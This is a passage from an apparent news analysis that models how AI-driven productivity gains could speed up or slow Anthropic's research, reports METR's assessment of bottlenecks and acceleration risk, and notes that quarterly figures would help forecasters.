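Suppose that each additional point on the index takes 5% more research than the point before. If each point also makes the company 7% more productive, each takes slightly less time than the last. After 28 points, about a year's progress at Anthropic's estimated current rate, the pace would be 1.7 times as fast. If each point makes the company only 3% more productive, the pace would fall to 0.6 times its starting level over the same 28 points. A small difference in how much each point raises productivity can therefore determine whether progress keeps accelerating or slows down.

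A single estimate of 1.9 can't distinguish these cases. A company that gave capable coding agents to all its staff could double its pace once and then get no faster. Evidence of a continuing feedback loop would have to show the pace rising from one period to the next by more than added staff or computing could explain.

METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months. It found no evidence that a shortage of data, computing or new algorithms would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it wasn't confident in its final assessment. Anthropic redacted details of the bottlenecks, so outside researchers can't examine the part of the argument that matters most for dates beyond 2027.

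On 5 November, McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress "in the coming weeks". Quarterly figures would help forecasters more than another full-year average. If the pace doubled in late 2025 and then stayed level, hiring and other one-off changes could explain much of the increase. If it kept rising through 2026 as the internal models improved, AI would be a much more likely cause.
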